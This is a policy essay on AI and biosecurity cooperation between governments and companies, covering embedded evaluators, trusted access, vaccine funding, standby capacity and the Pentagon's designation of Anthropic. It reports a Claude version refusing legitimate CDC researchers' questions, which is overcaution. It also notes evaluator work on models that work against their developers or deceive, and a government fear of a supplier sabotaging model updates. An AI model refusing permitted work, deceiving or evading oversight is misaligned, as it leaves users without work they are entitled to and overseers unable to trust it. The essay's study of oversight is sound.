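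In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The two companies have since interpreted the promise quite differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)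 reports that Anthropic can remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Infobae describes a three-level system and places SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, at the lowest level, which carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing. Biology reports are worth checking before publication because their details could help an attacker, but Anthropic could protect those details with the narrow cuts it applies to METR. A general right of approval also lets the company hold back conclusions that are merely embarrassing.

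Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by publishing a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

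OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data where their task requires it.

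Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most to report, especially as OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

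Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because colleagues at a company don't normally need permission to talk to each other. The pilot may satisfy the weaker promise of independent assessment that OpenAI made in the White House accord of 29 September.

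Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can still find serious problems where they look, but a clean report from them wouldn't show that the rest of the company is safe.

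According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four evaluators embedded at OpenAI will mostly study whether models work against their developers and whether the company would notice. None is assigned to check how well OpenAI stops a person who wants help with a pathogen. Government testers could check this, since they know more about such people. In return, the embedded evaluators could confirm that the model a company gives CAISI is as capable as the one its own staff use.

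### Trusted access

Testing shows the government how a powerful model could help an attacker. Trusted access lets defenders use the same abilities first. Without trusted access, a company that delays a dangerous model protects the public only until a competitor releases a similar one, and defenders are no better prepared when that happens.

The largest example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security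 groups. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that, in the few weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

An organisation qualifies if many other people depend on its software, and Anthropic decides which ones to admit. One objection is that a private company then chooses who is protected. A large bank was among the first partners, while a small hospital or water company had to wait. The choice can also affect competition. Fortune reported that shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11% after news of the model leaked. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners, which may have given them an advantage over the others.

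Anthropic's defenders can reply that organizations without access to the model benefit too. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. Giving access first to the makers of common software probably protects more people than giving it to hospitals one by one. But this helps only with software that a partner maintains, not with a hospital's own programs. An update can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it at greater risk.

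Access also does little for an organisation that can't act on what it learns. A small utility with one technician, for example, may need a second technician more than it needs the model. Anthropic now says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, and it has begun to offer other trusted security teams, on request, the tools it built for its partners.

A government could limit the company's discretion over who gets access without choosing the users itself. It could ask the company to publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses someone and allow an appeal. It could also nominate organisations whose failure would hurt many people, such as regional hospitals, and pay for the staff they need to use the access. If officials chose all the users, they might favour political allies, and companies would have less reason to offer access at all. Users also cannot count on keeping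 a model once they have it, as Anthropic's customers found when the US government made the company withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

OpenAI's Rosalind programme brings trusted access to biodefence, and both companies have promised similar access to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Choosing users is harder in biodefence than in cybersecurity. No laboratory is responsible for a virus in the way that a company is responsible for repairing the software it maintains. The knowledge that helps a scientist design a treatment can also overlap with what someone would need to make the virus more dangerous. Besides checking that an applicant works at a real university, the developer therefore needs to know what the project is for, who supervises it and whether the laboratory can handle the material safely. It should also keep monitoring use after it grants access.

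An AI developer is poorly placed to judge most of what matters about a laboratory applying for access. Health agencies and funders already inspect laboratories and review risky experiments, and intelligence agencies may know something about an applicant that the developer can't find out. All of these bodies could advise on applications while the developer watches for misuse. But strict checks would favour famous institutions, and a new pathogen may first appear in a country whose laboratories have never dealt with OpenAI. Developers and health agencies could vet some of those laboratories in advance so that they don't have to apply during an outbreak.

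## Paying for cooperation and emergency capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic can give a laboratory trusted access fairly cheaply because many users share the same model, but a vaccine manufacturer that lends out a production line can't use it for anything else. If a government wants drugs that few people will buy, or factories that it may never use, it usually has to pay for them. How it pays affects which companies take part and who loses money when a project fails.

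### Six ways to pay

| Tool | What changes hands | Who bears the loss if the project fails | Firms it tends to attract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The government pays for work as it proceeds | Mostly the government | Universities, start-ups and established federal contractors |
| Other transaction agreement | The government pays on terms the two sides negotiate, often at milestones | Both, in whatever shares they agree | Companies that don't normally work for government |
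| Advance purchase commitment | The government promises to buy a product if it works | The company | Companies with plenty of cash, or with investors who trust the promise |
| Tax credit | The company pays less tax on approved spending | Mostly the company | Profitable companies |
| Purchasing preference | Suppliers that meet a standard get government-funded business | The company | Suppliers with many publicly funded customers |
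| Contribution in kind | One side gives the other equipment, data, computing or staff time | Whoever made the contribution | Companies with something cheap to share, or in need of something only government has |

An ordinary federal research contract imposes many rules on accounting, audits and the ownership of inventions. Large defence contractors employ people who know these rules, but a young biotech company doesn't, and it may fear losing control of its main patent. An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most of these rules, so the two sides can negotiate each point. But the public may get weaker rights to inventions it paid for, and less information about how the company spent the money.

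The choice between a research contract and an advance purchase commitment matters most for new drugs and vaccines. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vaccine costs $200 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working. Under a research contract, the government pays the $200 million and gets nothing three times out of four. Under an advance purchase commitment, it pays only if the vaccine works, but the company will want at least $800 million on top of its production costs, because a 25% chance of $800 million is worth $200 million. On average, the government spends the same either way. But under the purchase commitment, the company has to raise the $200 million upfront, which most start-ups can't do.

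The company also has to believe the promise. If it sees a 20% chance that a later government will refuse to buy, it needs a promise of $1 billion instead of $800 million for the same vaccine. A buyer with a poor reputation therefore has to offer more, and companies may still decline.

Research contracts have the opposite weakness. A company that gets paid whether or not it succeeds may continue a project it would have dropped if it were spending its own money. Milestone payments reduce this problem if officials are willing to stop paying when a company misses a milestone.

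Tax credits are easier to run, because officials don't have to pick projects. But if a credit covers 20% of a $10 million project, the company still loses $8 million if the project fails. Some of the money also goes to companies that would have done the work anyway.

### From BioShield to Warp Speed

The United States began with advance purchases. CSIS's *Twenty Years of Project BioShield* (2024) recounts that Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004 in response to the anthrax attacks of 2001. The act set aside about $5.6 billion to buy emergency drugs and vaccines over ten years. Bio.News, the website of the biotechnology industry's trade association, reports that the law directed this money to products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers classed as "material threats". This gave companies a buyer for products that no hospital would order, but a fund designed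 for listed threats is poorly suited to a pathogen that is not yet on the list.

BioShield's first large contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with nearly all of the money due on delivery. VaxGen, which didn't have the cash to absorb a long delay, ran into technical trouble and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The department cancelled the contract in December 2006. Payment on delivery limited taxpayers' losses to a small sum, but after two years there was still no new vaccine.

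Congress created BARDA in the same month to pay for the expensive stage between early research and purchase. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University credits BARDA's partnerships with helping 95 products win approval, licensure or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including some for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research, counts at least 93 projects against drug-resistant infections and at least 127 COVID-19 products that BARDA has advanced, though many of those did not need approval to be counted. These counts don't measure what each success cost or how many products companies would have developed without help. Still, few companies would have developed a smallpox treatment for ordinary customers, since the disease no longer exists in nature.

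Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, used several methods to back six COVID-19 vaccine candidates. By the end of August, the government had committed roughly $11 billion to their makers. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, got almost $1 billion for development and an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion. Pfizer could afford to risk its own money and took no American development funding. It accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it.

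The FDA authorised both vaccines in December 2020, a third from Johnson & Johnson the following February, and Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorised the candidates from AstraZeneca or from Sanofi and GSK, to which the government had committed up to $1.2 billion and $2.1 billion respectively. Those two contracts weren't necessarily mistakes, because funding several candidates reduced the risk that all of them would fail. If each of the six had an independent, even chance of success, the chance that all would fail was 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 2 for a single candidate.

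Warp Speed also paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Sherwood Randall argues that production was still the weak point. Scientists designed candidates within days and regulators authorised them within months, but it took about a year to make enough for the whole country, partly because officials had to improvise contracts during the emergency. The programme also relied heavily on the Defense Department's contracting powers and logistics, which may not be available if the next outbreak coincides with a war.

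Officials should be careful about treating Warp Speed as a general model. In 2020 every company knew that governments would buy a working COVID-19 vaccine in enormous quantities. Companies have no such assurance for a vaccine against an engineered virus that may never appear, so their willingness to develop one depends much more on the government's own promise to buy it.

### A buyer that changes its mind

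That promise became less believable in 2025. In May the US health department cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains, which the previous administration had made four months earlier. On 5 August the department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. A manufacturer can redesign one quickly by changing the instructions, which is why Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech developed Covid-19 vaccines so fast in 2020.

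Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, pointing out that the vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death even though protection against infection faded. His department said it would let some late-stage contracts finish and that other uses of mRNA were unaffected.

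A new government has to be free to drop projects it thinks are failing, and federal contracts normally let it cancel for its own convenience. But the cancellation covered a whole technology rather than just the projects that had missed their targets, so a company could have met every milestone and still lost its funding. Other companies can now see that scientific success doesn't protect them from a change of secretary. There is no good public estimate of how many have turned down government work as a result. The earlier vaccine example suggests that companies would ask for higher prices and more money up front, and that some wouldn't bid.

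A contract could make cancellation more expensive for the government without forbidding it. For example, if the government cancelled a project that was on schedule, it could have to pay a cancellation fee equal to the company's costs plus 15%, which would reduce investors' losses. A company that missed a milestone would lose its right to the fee, so it couldn't profit from failure.

BARDA's legal status is also uncertain. The law that authorises it and other preparedness programmes expired in autumn 2023, and Congress has kept them going with short-term extensions. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, from the association of state health officials (ASTHO), reports that a renewal was in the 2024 year-end funding package until members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope. New sponsors took up the bill in 2026.

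Friedrichs's February 2026 report, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, presents the proposals of a bipartisan working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Friedrichs notes that the administration had proposed cutting BARDA's funding by 35%, and that every administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats but Congress has never fully funded one. The group wants Congress to renew BARDA's authority and let the defence, health and agriculture departments form partnerships modelled on Warp Speed. It also wants a White House office with power over biodefence budgets to give Congress a single investment plan. To encourage companies to invest in biosafety and biosecurity, the group suggests tax incentives and preferences for domestic products.

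These proposals address the right problem, but most depend on Congress, whose short-term funding helped cause it. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Mauroni takes the report seriously but sees little or no desire in Congress to change anything.

### Buying DNA only from companies that screen

One of the group's proposals would need very little new money. It would require all institutions subject to US laws, regulations or funding agreements to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen both orders and customers. JCVI, a genomics research institute, suggested a version of this for federal grantees and contractors about five years after the government issued its first screening guidance in 2010. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz has also urged research funders to use their market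 power this way.

A purchasing rule works by shifting the commercial advantage to suppliers that screen their orders. In the earlier example, a DNA company spent $8 checking each order while its competitor spent nothing. Suppose federally funded researchers place 60 of every 100 orders and must buy from a company that screens. The competitor still saves $8 per order but can compete for only the other 40, so most suppliers would probably screen.

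As worded, the CSIS proposal would cover private companies subject to US law even if they have never received a grant, whereas the government's November 2026 rule applies to federally funded buyers. The wider coverage matters for security because an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. A rule limited to grantees could also leave a small group of suppliers that specialise in customers who want to avoid screening. The narrower rule would still help if it led most suppliers to screen every customer, since a supplier that has paid for a screening system has little reason to switch it off for private customers.

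Buyers and suppliers would have to absorb the cost of screening, which may become harder to ignore. Sherwood Randall argues that screening will take up a growing share of budgets as the underlying technology gets cheaper, and recommends considering tax refunds or subsidies for it. If the price of an order fell from $200 to $80, for example, an $8 check would rise from 4% of the price to 10%. A refund for each screened order would keep careful suppliers competitive, but the government would need to audit the quality of the checks to avoid paying for quick ones that catch nothing.

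### How airlines keep aircraft in reserve

Buying a product in advance works only if the buyer knows which product will be needed. For an unknown pathogen, a government may do better to secure standby capacity, meaning private equipment, computing or staff that it can call on under an existing contract. The best-established American example is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951.

Airlines that pledge aircraft to the military keep using them for ordinary flights. In return, they get the military's peacetime charter business, as the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains. An airline must commit at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft, or 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each aircraft. TWZ's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is* counted 24 airlines and 450 aircraft in the fleet in August 2021.

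According to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the military asks for volunteers first and activates the reserve only if too few come forward. It can call up aircraft in three stages: for a regional crisis, a major war, and national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 to 72 hours to provide them, depending on the stage. They keep operational control of the aircraft and may refuse a mission because of its operational risk, which makes signing up less alarming.

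The military has activated the reserve only three times, for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The last call-up took 18 aircraft, or 4% of the fleet. Airlines have therefore received decades of business in return for rare and often modest disruption.

But the value of that business isn't stable. Sherwood Randall cites annual contracts with participating airlines worth $2.1 billion in both 2022 and 2023, but only $736.5 million in 2024. If the military flies less in peacetime, airlines have less incentive to join, although the military would need them just as much in a war. Gourdin, a logistics scholar, had already argued that changes in trade, commercial aviation and defence policy would require changes to the arrangement.

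### What standby capacity costs

The airlines' arrangement is cheap mainly because pledged aircraft don't sit in hangars. The same principle could apply to a drug factory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a contract manufacturer's plant earns $100 million a year, and that the government wants first call on 20% of it. If that fifth of the plant stands idle, the company gives up about $20 million a year. (The true cost would be somewhat lower, since an idle line uses no materials.)

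Now suppose the company can use the whole plant until the government needs it. Each year there is a 5% chance of an emergency, which would cost the company $60 million in broken contracts and lost customers. The expected cost is $3 million a year, which is $17 million less than keeping the capacity idle.

The cheaper arrangement is also slower, because the company has to finish or discard its current batch, clean the line and prepare it for another product. If the chance of an emergency is 5% a year, one comes every 20 years on average, and the government would pay an extra $340 million over that time to keep the capacity idle and ready. If this saved six weeks, it would be worthwhile only if six weeks of output from one-fifth of a plant was worth more than the extra payment. It almost certainly wouldn't be in a small outbreak, but it might be in a pandemic if a shortage of manufacturing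 was delaying the vaccine.

A flat payment of $3 million a year would be a bad way to buy the cheaper arrangement. If the emergency came in the second year, the company would have collected $6 million but would face a $60 million loss, so it would try to get out of the contract. The government could instead pay $1 million a year for inspections and drills, and promise to cover the $60 million if it calls on the company. Its expected cost would then be $4 million a year, and the company would have much less reason to break the contract. The contract should also say how to calculate the loss, because in a pandemic other customers may offer far more than usual for the same production line.

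### When reserved capacity doesn't work

A government can pay for emergency capacity and still not have it, as happened with Emergent BioSolutions. In 2012 the US health department gave the company a contract worth about $163 million to prepare a factory in Baltimore for emergency vaccine production. In 2020 the government agreed to pay it a further $628 million, mainly to reserve space there for COVID-19 vaccines. The plant had done little large-scale commercial manufacturing, and in June 2020 an Operation Warp Speed official warned about its staffing and quality control.

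Emergent was making vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at the plant. In March 2021 it became known that ingredients from one had contaminated a batch of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA stopped production the next month, and the government and Emergent ended the contract in November. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that the company's poor quality control had wasted nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

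The public bore most of the risk because the reservation payments didn't depend on usable doses. The airlines, by contrast, must have provided comparable commercial service for a year before they can make an offer. Air Mobility Command says military inspectors then examine an airline's aircraft, training and maintenance on site, and the military reviews its safety, performance and finances every six months. The FDA also inspected Emergent's plant, but the government needed the space so badly in 2020 that it went ahead despite the warnings.

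A drug factory that makes commercial products every week has to keep its staff trained and its quality systems working or it loses customers, while an idle factory lacks that pressure. This is a reason, besides lower cost, to prefer capacity that a company uses commercially until the government needs it. A government could also withhold part of the annual fee until the plant passes an unannounced drill by producing a usable test batch, and could avoid relying on one building for two vaccines.

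### A biological readiness reserve

Sherwood Randall wants Congress to create a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve modelled on the airlines' arrangement. Companies would volunteer a share of their capacity, perhaps 10%, and use it commercially between emergencies. The government would help pay for new capacity and act as an "anchor tenant", a reliable early customer whose business makes it easier to finance a building. The reserve would have four parts:

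- laboratories and design firms, which would study a new pathogen and design treatments;
- computing power, for running biological models and simulations;
- advanced development, including clinical trials and quality checks;
- manufacturing, such as mRNA production and the lines that fill vials.

Members would get some mix of minimum yearly contracts, standby payments and faster contracting. They could also receive in-kind help such as priority access to government samples, reagents and data. Smaller outbreaks would trigger a lower level of activation than a national emergency. The secretaries of defence and health might have to agree before calling on companies. Regular exercises would test how quickly members could increase production.

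The proposal needs new law in several places. No statute clearly authorises the government to reserve private biological capacity in peacetime, and no common system exists for certifying that a laboratory can do a particular job. Existing liability protection mostly begins when the health secretary declares an emergency, so it wouldn't cover all the preparation. Sherwood Randall also suggests "no-year" money, which an agency can keep after the financial year ends. That would make the government's promise more believable, though Congress could still take the money back.

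The plan is harder to apply to biology than to aviation. The military moves people and cargo constantly, so it can offer airlines a lot of peacetime flying. The health department has no comparable daily need for emergency vaccines. It could buy routine ones, or pay companies to make small batches of experimental vaccines against different families of viruses, which would also be useful practice. Without such work, the minimum contracts would effectively be subsidies.

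Aircraft are much easier to convert to emergency use than vaccine factories. A passenger plane can carry soldiers within days, but a factory may need months of preparation before it can make another company's vaccine, and a production line built for one kind of vaccine may be useless for another. A vaccine manufacturing reserve would therefore need several kinds of plant, with the instructions and regulatory paperwork prepared as far as possible in advance.

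Computing power fits the airline model much better because operators can quickly move it from one task to another. In 2020, a consortium of national laboratories, companies and universities that eventually had 43 participants pooled supercomputers for COVID-19 research. A government blueprint for a permanent computing reserve followed in October 2021, but no administration has fully carried it out. A 2024 exercise showed that agencies still needed formal authority to take part and share resources. If the government can't finish the computing reserve, which is the easiest part, in five years, the manufacturing part will need much stronger political support.

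### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

AI companies often contribute credits, which let the recipient use their models without paying. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced $200 million over four years in grants, credits and technical support, partly for health work in poorer countries. Sherwood Randall welcomes such gifts but says a government can't quickly direct them to where they're needed in a crisis.

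Company contributions make up most of the support announced for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, puts the total at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the rest as credits, model access and technical support.

The government chose to make the lab an independent non-profit so that it could hire quickly and move as fast as a company. It will initially work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Scientists from universities, industry and charities will advise it, and it will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will provide models and expertise. Eastern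 Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that many details of the lab's remit and operations have yet to emerge. A separate £65 million will go to biological surveillance and countermeasures.

The lab has less to spend than the headline figure suggests. Credits can't pay a virologist's salary or equip a secure laboratory, so the £100 million of public money has to cover most of those costs unless donors add to it. Credits also cost a company less than their face value. If OpenAI spends 40p (an invented figure) to provide what it sells for £1, then £100 million in credits costs the company £40 million. The credits may also be worth less than £100 million to the lab if it wouldn't have bought that much at full price.

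Whether to rely on these particular companies is a harder question. The Cabinet Office says that increasingly capable AI creates new biological risks and could make harmful activity easier. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be getting good publicity for helping to pay for protection against a danger that their own products may increase. Critics could fairly worry that researchers who depend on a company's credits will hesitate to say that its latest model is unsafe. The companies also have other ties to government. Matt Clifford, whom Reid quotes praising the lab, leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

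There is a good case for accepting the help anyway. If these companies' products add to the risk, it seems reasonable for them to help pay to reduce it. A handful of companies also own the most capable models, and a lab that refused to use them would be worse at finding treatments. The lab's first tasks don't include judging whether the companies' models are safe. UK AISI does that with public money, and received another £120 million in the same announcement. The conflict of interest would become much more serious if the government later asked the lab to test its donors' models or advise on regulating them.

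Dependence may be a bigger practical problem than bias. A company can end its support when its finances or managers change. The United States could also interfere, as it reportedly has with UK AISI's access to new models. A lab that built its outbreak warnings around one American model could lose access to the next version when it needs it.

The British government could use its contracts with the companies to reduce both problems. It could publish the terms and guarantee researchers the right to publish criticism without a donor's approval. Each company could promise at least a year's notice before withdrawing a model. The lab could also test its most important systems on a second company's model and on one it can run on its own computers, even if those models work less well. It should also keep enough cash to buy access at the normal price for a while, because a donor has less influence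 over a lab that can do without the donation.

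## Using compulsion without losing the partner

A government that relies on voluntary cooperation depends on companies that can change their minds. Often this doesn't matter much. If one AI developer stays out of an information-sharing scheme, the others can still warn each other. But one DNA synthesis company that refuses to screen its orders can undo much of the others' work.

Voluntary cooperation also tends to fail when a company would have to reveal its own mistakes, or when an emergency leaves no time to negotiate. Sometimes the only company that has what the government needs refuses to provide it. In these cases a government may have to use compulsion, but compulsion gets only what officials know to ask for. Even if a law requires developers to file incident reports, the government still depends on engineers' willingness to call its testers when something about a new model looks odd.

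### What each tool does

Reporting and audit laws apply to every company of a given kind. They may require a company to tell a regulator about certain incidents, publish a safety plan or let an outsider check its work. A cooperative company usually finds these laws easier to accept than an order aimed at it alone, because they treat its competitors the same way.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. President Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. Another part of the act lets officials demand information from industry, and Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement lasted only 15 months.

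The act is better suited to factories than to AI models. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. If officials demanded a model without usage limits, the developer could argue that it doesn't sell such a product. Officials could reply that the model is the same and only the contract differs.

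Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens inside the United States. The department can do this without first writing a general rule. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell some of its AI chips to China. Acting by letter is fast, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. A control on an AI model could also affect Americans, because a developer that can't tell which users are foreign might have to block everyone.

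A supply chain risk designation keeps a supplier out of government systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 allows this for the Defense Department's national security systems. Congress wrote it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude suppliers and subcontractors more generally. The BIOSECURE Act uses a similar purchasing ban against listed biotechnology companies. A designation can cost a supplier far more than its government sales if other customers drop it too.

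### How the Pentagon came to designate Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that went well until early 2026. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

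In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, and invoking the Act that the government could not do without it.

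Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determination under both statutes followed on 3 March.

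The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute's brief supporting the government argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Commanders could not rely on such a call during an operation. Michael also wrote that the department would be operating a "black box" that its maker might alter.

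Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Both sides therefore accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The lawsuits concern what the government did beyond that. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose to use a rarely used statute.

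### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the statutes send challenges to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case before her continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as the judges. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

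The final rulings also differed. The D.C. Circuit column draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| Issue | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the risk must come from an "adversary" | No, it can come from "any person" |
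| Did the Pentagon rule out milder measures? | No, nothing suggests that it considered any | Yes, it showed that none would do |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, the error was harmless |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it responded to the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation and related orders | The exclusion stands |

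Lin found the government's explanation unconvincing partly because it kept changing. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, although the department tests each new version before using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

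The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority considered it reasonable to fear a refusal during combat, whatever the company intended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

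The evidence looks weaker in the California record. The researchers who met refusals worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The complaint about an operation came from a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

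Henderson dissented and, Steptoe reports, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA as well. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress itself described the law's purpose differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

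On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

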